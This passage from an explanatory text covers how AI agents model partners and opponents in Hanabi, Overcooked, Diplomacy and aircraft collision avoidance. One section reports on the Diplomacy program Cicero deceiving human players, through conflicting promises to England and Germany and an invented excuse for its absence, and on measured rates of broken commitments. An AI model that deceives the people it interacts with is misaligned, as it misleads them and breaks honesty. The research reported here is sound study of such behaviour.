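| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with the extra exercise | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-Play with the extra exercise | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, so they reveal nothing about how an agent will do with strangers.

Twenty members of a board game club then each played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. Fifteen of them scored higher with the Other-Play agent, and two scored the same with both. Pairs of people on a Hanabi website averaged 17, according to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021). Hu and colleagues counted the points on the table even when three wrong plays had ended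 the game, which happened in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. Under the common rule that such games score 0, the self-play agent could have averaged at most 3.75.

That self-play agent had done reasonably well in cross-play, averaging 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their seed. Agents trained by the same method can share habits that people lack, so a good cross-play score is weak evidence that an agent will play well with people. Hu and colleagues treat it as a necessary condition, since an agent that cannot play with others trained the same way is unlikely to manage with a person.

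Other-Play also leaves some codes intact. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", and shuffling the colours does not change that code. The developer must also supply the symmetries, and Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) note in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* that finding them is computationally hard. They instead trained a series of agents, each learning to play with the one before it, and got competitive results by training all the levels at once. Hu and colleagues had previously tried a version of this method without success. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) keeps Other-Play but learns the symmetries, including some that are not simple relabellings.

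### Training with a population

A population method lets conventions form and trains an agent to cope with many of them. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, introduced Fictitious Co-Play, which works as follows:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, each from a different seed, so that they arrive at different conventions.
2. Save three copies of each: one untrained, one from the point where it earned half its final score, and one fully trained. These copies, called checkpoints, stand for different levels of skill.
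3. Freeze all 96 partners, so that they no longer learn.
4. Train a new agent with partners drawn at random from this pool. It learns a best response to the pool as a whole.

Suppose the two-lever game lasts ten rounds, and each partner in the pool always pulls the same lever. The new agent can guess in the first round and then copy its partner's last pull, for an expected score of 9.5. This strategy works because its partners never switch levers. If two agents with this strategy meet and start on different levers, each copies the other, so they swap levers every round and score nothing. People also adapt to their partners, but no partner in the pool does.

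In Overcooked, the early checkpoints were essential. Paired with a human model, the agent delivered 10.6 soups per game when the pool included early checkpoints and 4.7 when it didn't. With an untrained partner, it delivered 8.6 with them and 1.0 without. More seeds helped up to a point. Deliveries rose from 8.4 with a pool built from 4 agents to 10.6 with 32, but only to 10.8 with 128.

Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people play 20 one-minute games each. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups than teams with any other agent, including one trained with a human model. People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent, though their preference for it over the agent trained with a human model was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). It used both pots about as evenly as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

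This was an impressive result for a method with no human data, but the human model it beat was trained on little data. Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games per kitchen and used half of that data to train the model. Carroll and colleagues had about three times as many. The comparison doesn't show how a population would perform against a model trained on a lot of data.

Later methods mostly change how the pool gets its variety. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) lists several. One rewards a population for being unpredictable on average, another gives each partner slightly different random rewards, and a third trains a generative model that can produce unlimited new partners. Training for Overcooked may not require many partners. In *PopGen* (2026), a pool's measured variety stopped growing after the fourth partner, and adding that partner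 raised the trained agent's performance by 34%.

### What the kitchens test

More than 700 papers have used Overcooked to study coordination with new partners, according to *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026). In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) asked whether the game's five original kitchens test such coordination at all.

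An agent can fail with a stranger because their conventions clash, as with the levers, or because the stranger creates a situation the agent has never seen. The agents that Carroll and colleagues had published online had the second problem. When people left plates on several counters, the agents sometimes stood in a corner or kept picking up and putting down the same onion, even though they knew every step needed to make more soup.

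To separate the two causes, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents per kitchen by ordinary self-play and ten more by self-play from varied starting states. For the second group, they paired the agents with one another, saved every tenth state of those games, and started later training games from the saved states. Each agent still trained only with itself, so it could not learn a shared convention by practising with the others.

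| Kitchen | Ordinary: self-play | Ordinary: cross-play | Varied starts: self-play | Varied starts: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In two kitchens, agents had no trouble playing with unfamiliar partners. In the other three, varying the starting states alone recovered much of the loss. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the original Overcooked is unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination, because most failures come from unfamiliar situations. Most of the table supports this, but gaps of 71 points in Coordination Ring and 44 in Counter Circuit remain. Players can circulate clockwise or anticlockwise in both kitchens, so conflicting conventions may explain some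 of the remaining gap.

Their replacement, OvercookedV2, makes such clashes hard to avoid. In some of its kitchens, only one cook can see which recipe to make and must tell the other. Self-play agents invent signals, such as putting a certain ingredient on the middle counter. In one of the simpler kitchens, they scored 154 with themselves and −55 with strangers. Scores can be negative because pressing a button to reveal the recipe loses points, and a wrong delivery can too. Other-Play scored 4 with strangers and Fictitious Co-Play 46. Varied starts, which had worked so well before, scored −17. In kitchens where partners must work out a code during the game from whether each delivery succeeds, no method averaged more than 23 points with strangers. All these tests used artificial partners, and Gessler and colleagues say Fictitious Co-Play might have done better with a larger pool.

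Jha and colleagues ran the test that Carroll and colleagues had proposed in 2019. They trained a single agent by self-play on kitchens randomly generated from up to 1.16 × 10^17 possible layouts. With real people, it scored higher than agents trained with a population, and participants rated it a better partner than agents trained by any other method. Training in enough kitchens apparently teaches an agent to handle unfamiliar situations, including those that unfamiliar people create. This supports the explanation that Carroll and colleagues had thought unlikely.

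Varying the environment does not teach an agent which lever a new partner will pull. Zhang and colleagues tested agents on a version of the lever game with walking added, in which both players must reach the same one of two goals on a grid and stay there. An agent trained by self-play on many layouts coped well with new goal positions but lost points with new partners. When both the layout and the partner were new, it scored about half as much as an agent trained on many layouts with a population of partners. The combined method also scored highest in a study with 73 people, which used Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, the two kitchens where varied starts had left the largest gaps.

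### Whether artificial variety covers people

The main objection to populations is that their agents can differ greatly without resembling people. Every partner in a Fictitious Co-Play pool was fully or partly trained on the same reward. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a player who dislikes onions and cooks only tomato soup, a legitimate choice in that version of the game even if onion soup scores better. The Fictitious Co-Play agent ignored the player's moves and added onions to the tomatoes, which made the soup worthless. Training partners with more random seeds would not have helped, because none of them would have preferred tomato soup.

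One response is to build human limits into the partners, as *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) does with measured limits on perception and movement. The resulting partners' behaviour is broadly similar to that of real players but varies less from one partner to the next. The main test with people has not yet been run.

Defenders of populations can point to tests with human players. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, an agent that had never seen human play did better with people than one trained on it. In *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025), 40 people played with three agents, and the results agreed with those from artificial partners held back from training. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) checked more directly whether play with people resembled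 the conventions in the training pool. Its population-trained agent met 5,000 situations while playing Coordination Ring with 25 people, and in 2,349 of them the play clearly matched one of those conventions. The pool therefore contained some things that people do, but slightly more than half of the situations matched no single convention clearly.

These studies are good evidence that human data are not always necessary, but much weaker evidence about the player who wants tomatoes, because their participants had the same goal as the agents. Strouse and colleagues paid people 10 cents for every soup they delivered. This was a sensible way to get them to try hard, but it removed most of the reason to cook anything else. The games were also short, and the kitchens allow only a few good strategies.

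Hanabi leaves much more room for conventions, and the reply is less convincing there. Hu and colleagues tried population training in Hanabi and could not get high cross-play scores. In *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), 241 people each played with two Hanabi agents, and the agents that did better in cross-play with other artificial partners were not necessarily the ones people preferred.

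When conventions are this rich, developers may have to learn them from people. In Diplomacy, a game of negotiation, researchers have used records of human games to keep a learning agent close to human play. But such records come from particular groups. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) tests Hanabi agents with models of human players, learned from a dataset that includes 101,096 two-player games, and keeps those models on a server so that developers cannot train against them. Every game in the dataset follows the H-group conventions, a set of strategies popular on one website. An agent that does well in this test has learned to play with people who use those conventions, but it could still confuse players who don't know them.

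## Diplomacy: combining human records with strategic reasoning

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, each commanding a European power on the eve of the First World War. A player wins by controlling 18 of the 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Each turn, all players write orders for their units in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can hold its ground, move, carry an army across water, or support another unit, including another player's. All units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended province needs support. Players therefore have to cooperate to make progress, although only one of them can win.

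In the full game, players negotiate in private before each turn, and nothing binds them to their promises. In the *no-press* version they cannot talk, so their orders are their only signals. If nobody reaches 18 centres, a common scoring rule gives each player a score proportional to the square of their number of centres. The seven scores add up to 100%, so equally good players average one seventh, or 14.3%.

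In Diplomacy, the same person is often both a rival who can exploit a program's weaknesses, as in Go, and an ally whose conventions the program may not know, as in Hanabi.

### Why imitation and self-play both fall short

One way to simulate the other six players is to imitate recorded human games by behaviour cloning, as in the Overcooked studies. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) report in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* that cloned models play worse than the people they copy. A chess network trained on the games of players rated between 1900 and 1999 appears to play below the level of a 1950 player in all but the fastest games, probably because strong players look ahead while the network only predicts the next move from the position. Adding a short search that stayed close to the network's suggestions made it much stronger and raised the share of these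 players' moves it predicted from 53.2% to 54.3%. In no-press Diplomacy, pure imitation had an average score of 7.9% in a mixed pool of eight programs, about half of an equal share among seven players.

Self-play has the opposite problem. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA without human data. They first tested it on a two-player version, France against Austria, where the equilibrium guarantee holds as it does in Go. DORA played 26 games against top players of this version, who were allowed unlimited practice against it beforehand. It won all 13 games as Austria and scored 73% as France, the harder side. Like KataGo, DORA still lost to an opponent trained against a frozen copy of it; that opponent won 90.5% of the time.

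In the seven-player game, DORA's results depended on who filled the other seats. The researchers put one copy of each program in a game with six copies of another:

| Single program | Six imitators | Six imitators with search | Six DORAs | Six self-play programs started from human play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | – | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Imitator with search | 49.4% | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
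| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| Self-play started from human play | 45.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

DORA scored above an equal share against the weak imitators but below it against the imitators with search. Yet one of those searching imitators scored only 1.1% when it played against six DORAs, so a ranking by strength cannot explain how the two agents did against each other.

Bakhtin and colleagues attribute them to multiple equilibria. Suppose two allies want to take a province. Either one can attack while the other supports. Both plans work, but a support order must match the attack exactly, so if both allies give support, neither moves. This choice resembles the two levers, and it comes up repeatedly during a game. Six copies of one program make matching choices, but the outsider repeatedly fails to match them.

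The clearest evidence comes from two DORAs that differed only in their random seed. One scored 7.5% against six copies of the other, and the other scored 3.2% against six copies of the first. Since the same method produced both, a difference in skill is unlikely to explain why each did so badly when outnumbered.

Starting self-play from human games helped the program against human-like programs, as the bottom row of the table shows, but its play did not stay human-like. Jacob and colleagues found that the program correctly predicted only 37.8% of the orders people gave, compared with 29.1% for DORA.

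### The piKL formula

Jacob and colleagues proposed a method called piKL, which combines the two approaches. It assumes that each player wants a high payoff but also tends to play as people do. The player chooses a policy π to maximise

U(π) = u(π) − λ · D(π ‖ τ).

Here u(π) is the expected payoff, given what the other players do. The *anchor policy* τ is a network's imitation of human play. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another:

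D(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) · ln(π(a) / τ(a)), with the sum running over all actions a.

It is 0 when the two policies are identical and grows as π puts more weight on actions that people rarely choose. A larger λ penalizes departures from human play more heavily. If the other players' policies are fixed, the best π gives each action a probability proportional to τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) is that action's expected payoff.

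Suppose a player can either attack an ally or stay loyal. In the human records, players in this position attack 10% of the time. Attacking has an expected score of 0.22 and loyalty 0.20. The odds of an attack are then (0.1/0.9) · exp(0.02/λ), which gives:

| λ | Probability of attack |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 12% |
| 0.01 | 45% |
| 0.001 | almost 100% |

The player copies the records when λ is very large, but when λ is near zero it takes the better action almost every time, however unusual that action is. At λ = 0.01, attacking every time would score 0.197 (0.22 minus a penalty of 0.023), and copying the records would score 0.202 with no penalty. Attacking 45% of the time scores higher than either, at 0.205.

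The payoffs depend on the other players' policies, so piKL computes all seven policies together. On each turn, it considers up to 30 likely actions for every player, and a second network estimates the value of the resulting positions. piKL then repeatedly updates each player's policy in response to the others. The average policies approach an equilibrium of the modified game, in which no player can improve its own trade-off between payoff and human-like play by changing only its own policy. Jacob and colleagues also proved that the final policy's KL divergence from τ is at most a constant divided by λ, so doubling λ halves the limit.

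piKL then played games against six copies of the imitation policy. At λ = 0.1, it scored 1.4 times as much as the imitation policy and predicted people's orders about as well. At λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than a search with no penalty and was about 6% more accurate at predicting people's orders. A little imitation therefore made the program both stronger and more humanlike, although its opponents in this test were imitations of people.

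### Players of different skill

Using a single λ for everyone assumes that all players are equally good at finding the best move. With λ = 0.001 in the example, the chance that the player stays loyal is about two in a hundred million, so a planner could ignore that possibility. But real players include beginners who miss the attack and experts who rarely do.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues therefore draw each simulated player's λ at random from a range in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022). On every turn except the first, their program, Diplodocus, chooses among λ values of 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 with equal probability. In the example, players with these values attack with probabilities of almost 100%, almost 100%, 45% and 12%, or 64% on average. The predicted probability of loyalty is now 36%. This prediction accounts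 for all four types of player without requiring the program to identify which type it faces.

Diplodocus plays with the lowest value, 0.0001, but expects the other players' values to come from the whole range, so it plays to win against people who sometimes make human mistakes. The researchers also used the method during self-play, keeping τ fixed, so that the network that judges positions would learn how games continue between strong but human-like players. Self-play without the penalty moved further from human play as training went on. One version of Diplodocus became much stronger while still predicting human moves well.

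### Diplodocus against people

The tournament had 200 games and 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one of four programs, and each program played 50 games. The people knew that one player was a program but not which one. Two versions of Diplodocus took part. The "High" version had trained with λ values of 0.01 and 0.1, and the "Low" version with 0.0001 and 0.1. The other two programs were DORA and a best response to the imitation policy. The table gives some of the 43 players with at least five games, ranked by Elo, a rating that adjusts for the strength of the opposition:

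| Rank | Player | Elo | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Diplodocus-High | 181 | 27% | 50 |
| 2 | Highest-ranked person | 162 | 25% | 13 |
| 3 | Diplodocus-Low | 152 | 26% | 50 |
| 6 | Best response to imitation | 119 | 23% | 50 |
| 32 | DORA | −20 | 13% | 50 |

The standard errors are 3 to 6 percentage points, so the order at the top could easily be due to chance, and Bakhtin and colleagues do not claim that Diplodocus beats the best human players. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much harder to attribute to chance. Against a population of other programs, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 29% and 28%, while the program trained as a best response to the imitation policy scored only 18%. The researchers suggest that the best-response program had learned to expect blunders that the imitation policy makes more often than people do.

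Three expert players also reviewed games without knowing which program had played. All three named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest but disagreed about which one. One called Diplodocus-Low "exceptional" and another called it "very weak". All three rated DORA poorly. One wrote that it seemed to misjudge what people would do, for instance by repeatedly expecting Russia not to attack.

### Cicero and the full game

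In the full game, the simulated players must also talk. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), built Cicero, a program that combines a variant of piKL with a language model. They had records of 125,261 games from the website webDiplomacy. Of these, 40,408 included messages, about 12.9 million in total.

Cicero's anchor policy uses both the board and the conversation to predict what people will do, so a message can change the prediction. The piKL algorithm then weighs what people usually do after such a message against what the sender would gain by doing something else. Cicero doesn't separately judge whether the message is a lie.

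In one example, Cicero plays France and offers England a truce. If England agrees, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England will withdraw, and pulls back its own forces. If England replies that it can't trust France, Cicero predicts about a 90% chance of an attack and attacks first. If England agrees on condition that France leaves two important provinces, Cicero withdraws its fleet but keeps its armies in place, because moving them out would make France too vulnerable.

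The language model then writes messages to fit the moves Cicero has planned for itself and the moves it aims to get from the recipient. Filters remove messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or reveal too much.

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, with negotiation rounds limited to five minutes. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second of the 19 who played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants. The opponents did not know they were playing a program, and only one voiced a suspicion, in a chat after a game.

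### Honesty, and players who know about the bot

Bakhtin and colleagues described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talked to. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, disputed this with examples from its games. As France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England it would help defend that sea, and then told Germany that England believed the promise. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero cannot simply have changed its plans after making the promise, because it had already agreed to the invasion. After a ten-minute server outage on another occasion, Cicero explained its absence by saying it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

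The formula may explain why training on honest messages did not guarantee honest play. Cicero chooses the action with the highest value of u + λ · ln τ, with λ = 0.003. In the example above, if a promise of loyalty lowers the predicted chance of an attack to 0.1%, the penalty for attacking is about 0.021. This is slightly more than the gain of 0.02, so Cicero keeps its promise. If the gain were 0.03, Cicero would break it. Some false messages may have been mistakes, because in a small test the filter caught only 65% of the messages that contradicted Cicero's plans.

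Park and colleagues give examples but no rates. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) measured how often players broke their commitments in 24 games between people and several copies of Cicero. Their software flagged a broken commitment in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people and 1.5% of people's messages to each other. This suggests Cicero broke specific promises less often than people did. However, only about half of the flagged cases were real, and the software can't detect a player who proposes a general alliance in bad faith.

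Cicero won 20 of these games. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 if all the players had been equally strong. Its messages seem to have contributed little to its strength. In 180 games among copies of Cicero, being able to talk rather than sending random messages gained a copy at most about 0.2 supply centres, whereas playing France rather than Russia gained it 2.8. Cicero also persuaded people to change their orders in only 10.9% of its attempts, while people persuaded each other in 21.1% of theirs. Messages may matter more with human opponents, but the experiment with copies could not show this.

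This time, the participants knew that bots were playing, and they treated suspected bots differently. They marked 273 of their own messages to Cicero as lies (about 5.3% of the messages it received), and 45 of those to other people (about 2.0%). They also suspected Cicero of lying in 14.4% of its messages, twice the rate for people. Players who had met Cicero before were better at spotting it. By the end of a game, the average identification score was 0.81 out of 1, although under the usual definition of that score, a player who called everyone a bot would have scored about 0.8.

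Cicero's anchor policy came from games in which people believed they were playing other people. The lying rates are another example of policy dependence. The organisers of the Diplodocus tournament kept players anonymous partly to stop people from ganging up on the program. Anonymity made the test fairer, but it removed a reaction that the program would face if players could identify it.

### General-purpose language models

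More recent studies have tested ordinary language models without the special training. In *SPIN-Bench* (2025), most of the models tested, all except o1-preview, o1 and GPT-4o, could not finish even a minimal, single-player version of the game. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), a range of models played the full game with three rounds of negotiation per turn. Larger models generally scored higher, but their orders had error rates of 6% to 14%.

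These results are for models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may do much better. Their scores would still depend on the choice of opponents. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a fairly small open model. Using the same opponents each time makes the comparison fair and inexpensive to run, but DORA scored 22.8% against six copies of one program and 2.2% against six copies of another. A model that does well against six copies of Devstral could therefore score quite differently against six people.

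### How far the method travels

Diplomacy suited piKL unusually well because the website that hosted Cicero's league had recorded more than 100,000 games under the same rules. Few settings have records like these, and a new product or market has none at first. Traffic recordings are plentiful, though, and researchers have used a similar penalty to keep simulated drivers' behavior close to that of real drivers.

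The method also requires a payoff for each player. Diplomacy's scoring rule provides one that roughly matches what players want. For a customer or a pedestrian, the developer would have to guess the payoff, and a wrong guess would pull the predictions away from what people do. The anchor τ can partly correct for this. If players in the records often took revenge even when it lowered their own scores, τ includes that tendency, but the payoff term still pushes the prediction towards the action that scores best.

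The imitated policy is least reliable in positions that people have rarely reached, but λ stays the same, so the formula gives a probability based on a handful of similar positions as much weight as one based on thousands. If τ wrongly gives an action a probability of one in a million, then with λ = 0.1 the model would assign it a probability of at most about 2%, even if that action decided the whole game. If the action is not among the 30 candidates, the model assigns it zero probability.

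Cicero faced a gap of this kind when it planned to attack the player it was talking to. Its language model had to write a message consistent with the attack, but the records contained few examples because people rarely announce such plans honestly. Bakhtin and colleagues added a filter to catch messages that revealed too much.

Planning can make up for some missing data when the program chooses its own moves. One expert praised Diplodocus-High for winning as Austria by moving into Scandinavia, a situation that probably had little training data. Planning is less helpful for predicting other players' moves in such situations, because a person in an unfamiliar position may not find the best move, and the records do not show which mistake is likely.

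## Aircraft collision avoidance: certification with simulated pilots

Since the 1980s, engineers have tested aircraft collision avoidance systems against simulated pilots, and regulators have relied on the results when approving the systems. Each system has to work with at least two other agents: the pilot of its own aircraft, who may follow its advice late or not at all, and the pilot of the approaching aircraft, which is called the intruder. An air traffic controller may also be talking to both pilots.

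### What TCAS observes and advises

Large passenger and cargo aircraft worldwide must carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS; the current version is TCAS II). It is a last safeguard, after flight planning and air traffic control. It sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their identity and altitude. TCAS uses the delay before each reply to calculate the aircraft's distance, and the signal itself to estimate a rough bearing.

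When another aircraft comes close, TCAS issues a traffic alert so that the pilots can look for it. If there is a risk of collision, it issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction to climb, descend, level off or keep the present vertical speed. The pilots fly the manoeuvre themselves.

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss et al., 2025) describes how TCAS chooses an advisory for the pilot. The system extends both aircraft's flight paths in straight lines. If the aircraft will soon pass too close to each other, it calculates the effect of a climb and of a descent and chooses the direction that gives more vertical separation. It then picks the mildest advisory in that direction that separates the aircraft by a required distance, such as 400 feet. Each calculation uses the *standard pilot model*, in which the pilot does nothing for five seconds and then accelerates up or down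 at 0.25 g.

Engineers added many more rules to TCAS to cope with noisy measurements and unexpected behaviour. The rules interact, so even a small change requires extensive analysis. TCAS also gives many unnecessary alerts in today's busier airspace. Around 2010 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began supporting a successor, ACAS X.

### How ACAS X calculates its advice

ACAS X replaces most of the rules with a table of numbers. In the version that gives vertical advice, a situation consists of the difference in altitude, the two vertical speeds, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally. For each situation, the table lists the expected penalty for every advisory. Once a second, the system estimates the current situation, looks up the penalties and chooses the option with the lowest expected penalty, which may be to give no advisory.

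A *near mid-air collision* occurs when two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* (Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, 2011) assigns this event a penalty of 1. The penalty is 0.01 for issuing or reversing an advisory and 0.009 for strengthening one. With these penalties, a first advisory is worth issuing only if it lowers the chance of a near mid-air collision by more than about one percentage point.

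*Dynamic programming* fills in the table by working backwards from the moment of possible collision. Write J(s, a) for the expected cost of advisory a in situation s with k steps left, and J′ for the costs already calculated with k − 1 steps left. Then

J(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ T(s′ | s, a) · min J′(s′, a′), where the sum is over all next situations s′ and the minimum is over all advisories a′.

C is the cost of the advisory itself. T is the same averaged rule as in the pricing example, so it contains the designer's assumptions about both pilots.

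Suppose that a near-collision carries a penalty of 1 and a climb advisory carries a penalty of 0.01. One step before the possible collision, giving no advisory leaves a 40% chance of a near-collision, while a climb advisory leaves 10%. The expected penalty is 0.40 without the advisory and 0.01 + 0.10 = 0.11 with it, so the table records the climb as the best choice and 0.11 as that situation's expected penalty. One step earlier, an action that leads to that situation half the time and to safety otherwise has an expected penalty of 0.055 plus the penalty for the action itself. The calculation continues backwards until it has covered every situation. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, say that the problem may need 10 million situations and that an ordinary desktop computer solved it in about ten minutes.

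Reinforcement learning addresses the same kind of problem as dynamic programming, but learns from sampled experience. Dynamic programming needs all the probabilities in advance and calculates with all of them, so it suits problems small enough to fit in a table. Katz and colleagues note that deep reinforcement learning avoids the need to divide the situations into a finite grid, but say such techniques are often brittle. Both methods look for a best response to the simulated pilots, so both depend on how well those pilots are modelled.

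### A pilot who may not respond

The 2011 study replaced the fixed five-second delay with a 1 in 6 chance each second that the pilot starts to respond. The average delay is still five seconds, but about a third of these simulated pilots take longer than that, and 13% take longer than ten. ACAS X uses a model of this type.

Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer also compared two models of a pilot who is already descending when the advisory changes to a climb. In both, the pilot has a 1/4 probability of obeying the new advisory at each second. Until he does, he follows no advisory in the first model and keeps descending in the second. The system optimized for the second model reverses its advice in more situations, because a pilot who continues in the wrong direction needs more time to recover. It also strengthens some descent advisories that the system optimized for the first model leaves unchanged.

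During the flight, the system checks this assumption by observing the aircraft's vertical speed and updating the probability that the pilot is responding. If the pilot ignores a descent advisory, the system accounts for that in its next advisory without needing a special rule.

### Encounter models and the risk ratio

Real near-collisions are too rare to provide enough tests. Engineers therefore build an *encounter model*, a statistical model of how aircraft behave when they come close to each other. They find encounters in radar records and fit probabilities to altitudes, speeds, turns and climbs, including how these depend on each other, since aircraft at higher altitudes, for example, tend to fly faster. To produce a new encounter, a computer draws a starting position from the model and then draws the changes in motion step by step. The American models developed before ACAS X used nine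 months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States.

When air traffic controllers are in contact with both aircraft, their instructions make the two paths depend on each other, so one type of model samples the paths jointly. Another type samples them independently, for pilots who fly by sight without a controller's help. An intruder with no collision avoidance system flies its sampled path regardless of what the other aircraft does, as in log replay. This is reasonable if the intruder's pilot never notices the other aircraft, but less so if the pilot would see it and turn.

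Testers run many sampled encounters with and without the system. If near-collisions are very rare even in the model, they can sample dangerous encounters more often and weight each one less to compensate. For example, an encounter sampled at 100 times its normal rate counts as one hundredth of an encounter.

The *risk ratio* is the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. Suppose a million sampled encounters produce 2,000 near-collisions without the system and 250 with it. The risk ratio is 250/2,000 = 0.125, an eightfold reduction. The ratio does not separate the near-collisions that would have happened anyway, perhaps 200 of the 250, from the other 50, in which the system moved an aircraft into danger.

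Katz and colleagues report that earlier simulations of TCAS found about an eightfold reduction in collision risk when one aircraft had the system. When both had it and both pilots responded, the reduction was about 62-fold, a ratio of 0.016. A simple calculation shows how much this depends on the pilots. Treat these two ratios as the values when every equipped pilot responds correctly, and treat a pilot who does not follow the advisory as one who has no system. Suppose also that the two pilots act independently:

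| Share of pilots who follow advisories | Risk ratio, one aircraft equipped | Risk ratio, both equipped |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.125 | 0.016 |
| 90% | 0.21 | 0.046 |
| 75% | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| 55% | 0.52 | 0.27 |

If one pilot in ten fails to respond, the risk when both aircraft are equipped is nearly three times as high. These figures are rough. The table leaves out the partial protection that a weak or late response gives. But the second aircraft's system relies on the first pilot's manoeuvre, so ignoring an advisory can be worse than having no system.

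A system can perform well on average and still fail in cases that testers have not sampled. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) therefore used reinforcement learning to search for the most likely ways in which ACAS X could fail. This suits aviation better than searching for any winning sequence of moves, as the attackers in Go did, because pilots are normally trying to avoid a collision.

Engineers also check the simulations against real flights. While developing ACAS Xa, the planned replacement for TCAS, they flew 279 scripted encounters and used the data to correct their models. These flights covered only encounters in which the aircraft could stay a safe distance apart, because pilots cannot safely fly into a near-collision.

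### What pilots do in practice

*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) compared real pilots with the standard model. Michalski and Drozdowski, of the European air navigation organisation EUROCONTROL, had 12 months of radar data covering more than nine million flight hours. They examined 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds.

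By the criteria in the industry's guidance, pilots were correctly following only 38% of the advisories they could assess after eight seconds, and in 34% the aircraft was moving in the opposite direction. Among advisories that lasted at least 12 seconds, the share followed at that point was 55%. International federations of pilots and controllers called the trend alarming in IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*

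The 34% figure makes the pilots look worse than they were. Most advisories told a climbing or descending aircraft to level off, and an aircraft that was still slowing its climb after eight seconds counted as moving the wrong way. Even a pilot who matches the standard model exactly needs about 8.1 seconds to go from level flight to a descent of 1,500 feet per minute. Michalski and Drozdowski therefore used a second method, which allowed for the reaction time and the aircraft's starting speed. By this method, 55% were following after eight seconds and only 1% were manoeuvring the wrong way. But the results varied greatly with the type of advisory:

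| Advisory | Following after 8 seconds | Weak response | No response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 30% | 41% | 24% |
| Descend | 34% | 35% | 23% |
| Level off from a descent | 69% | 23% | 3% |
| Level off from a climb | 62% | 32% | 2% |

A model with a random delay fits some of this data. If each pilot had a 1 in 6 chance per second of starting to respond, 23% would still not have started after eight seconds, which is almost exactly the share seen for climbs and descents. But the model also predicts that about half of those pilots would respond in the next four seconds. In the radar data, 63 pilots had not responded to a climb or descend advisory after eight seconds, and 41 of the advisories were still active four seconds later. By then, only one of the 41 pilots had begun to respond in the right direction, while 36 had made no measurable response and four had moved the opposite way.

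This suggests that many of these pilots were never going to respond, rather than just being slow. A model with several types of pilot, like the range of λ values in Diplodocus, might describe them better. The evidence is limited because the radar data updated only every four seconds and some advisories may have ended because the pilot responded. Michalski and Drozdowski did not study the pilots' reasons.

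The missing responses probably matter for safety. In close encounters with a descend advisory, the aircraft passed on average 393 feet apart vertically when the pilot followed the advisory and 250 feet apart when the pilot did not respond, though these averages come from only five and nine encounters respectively. TCAS was also switched off, broken or absent on 1.4% of airline flights in a two-week sample, and a simulation in which every airliner has a working system leaves those flights out.

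### Überlingen

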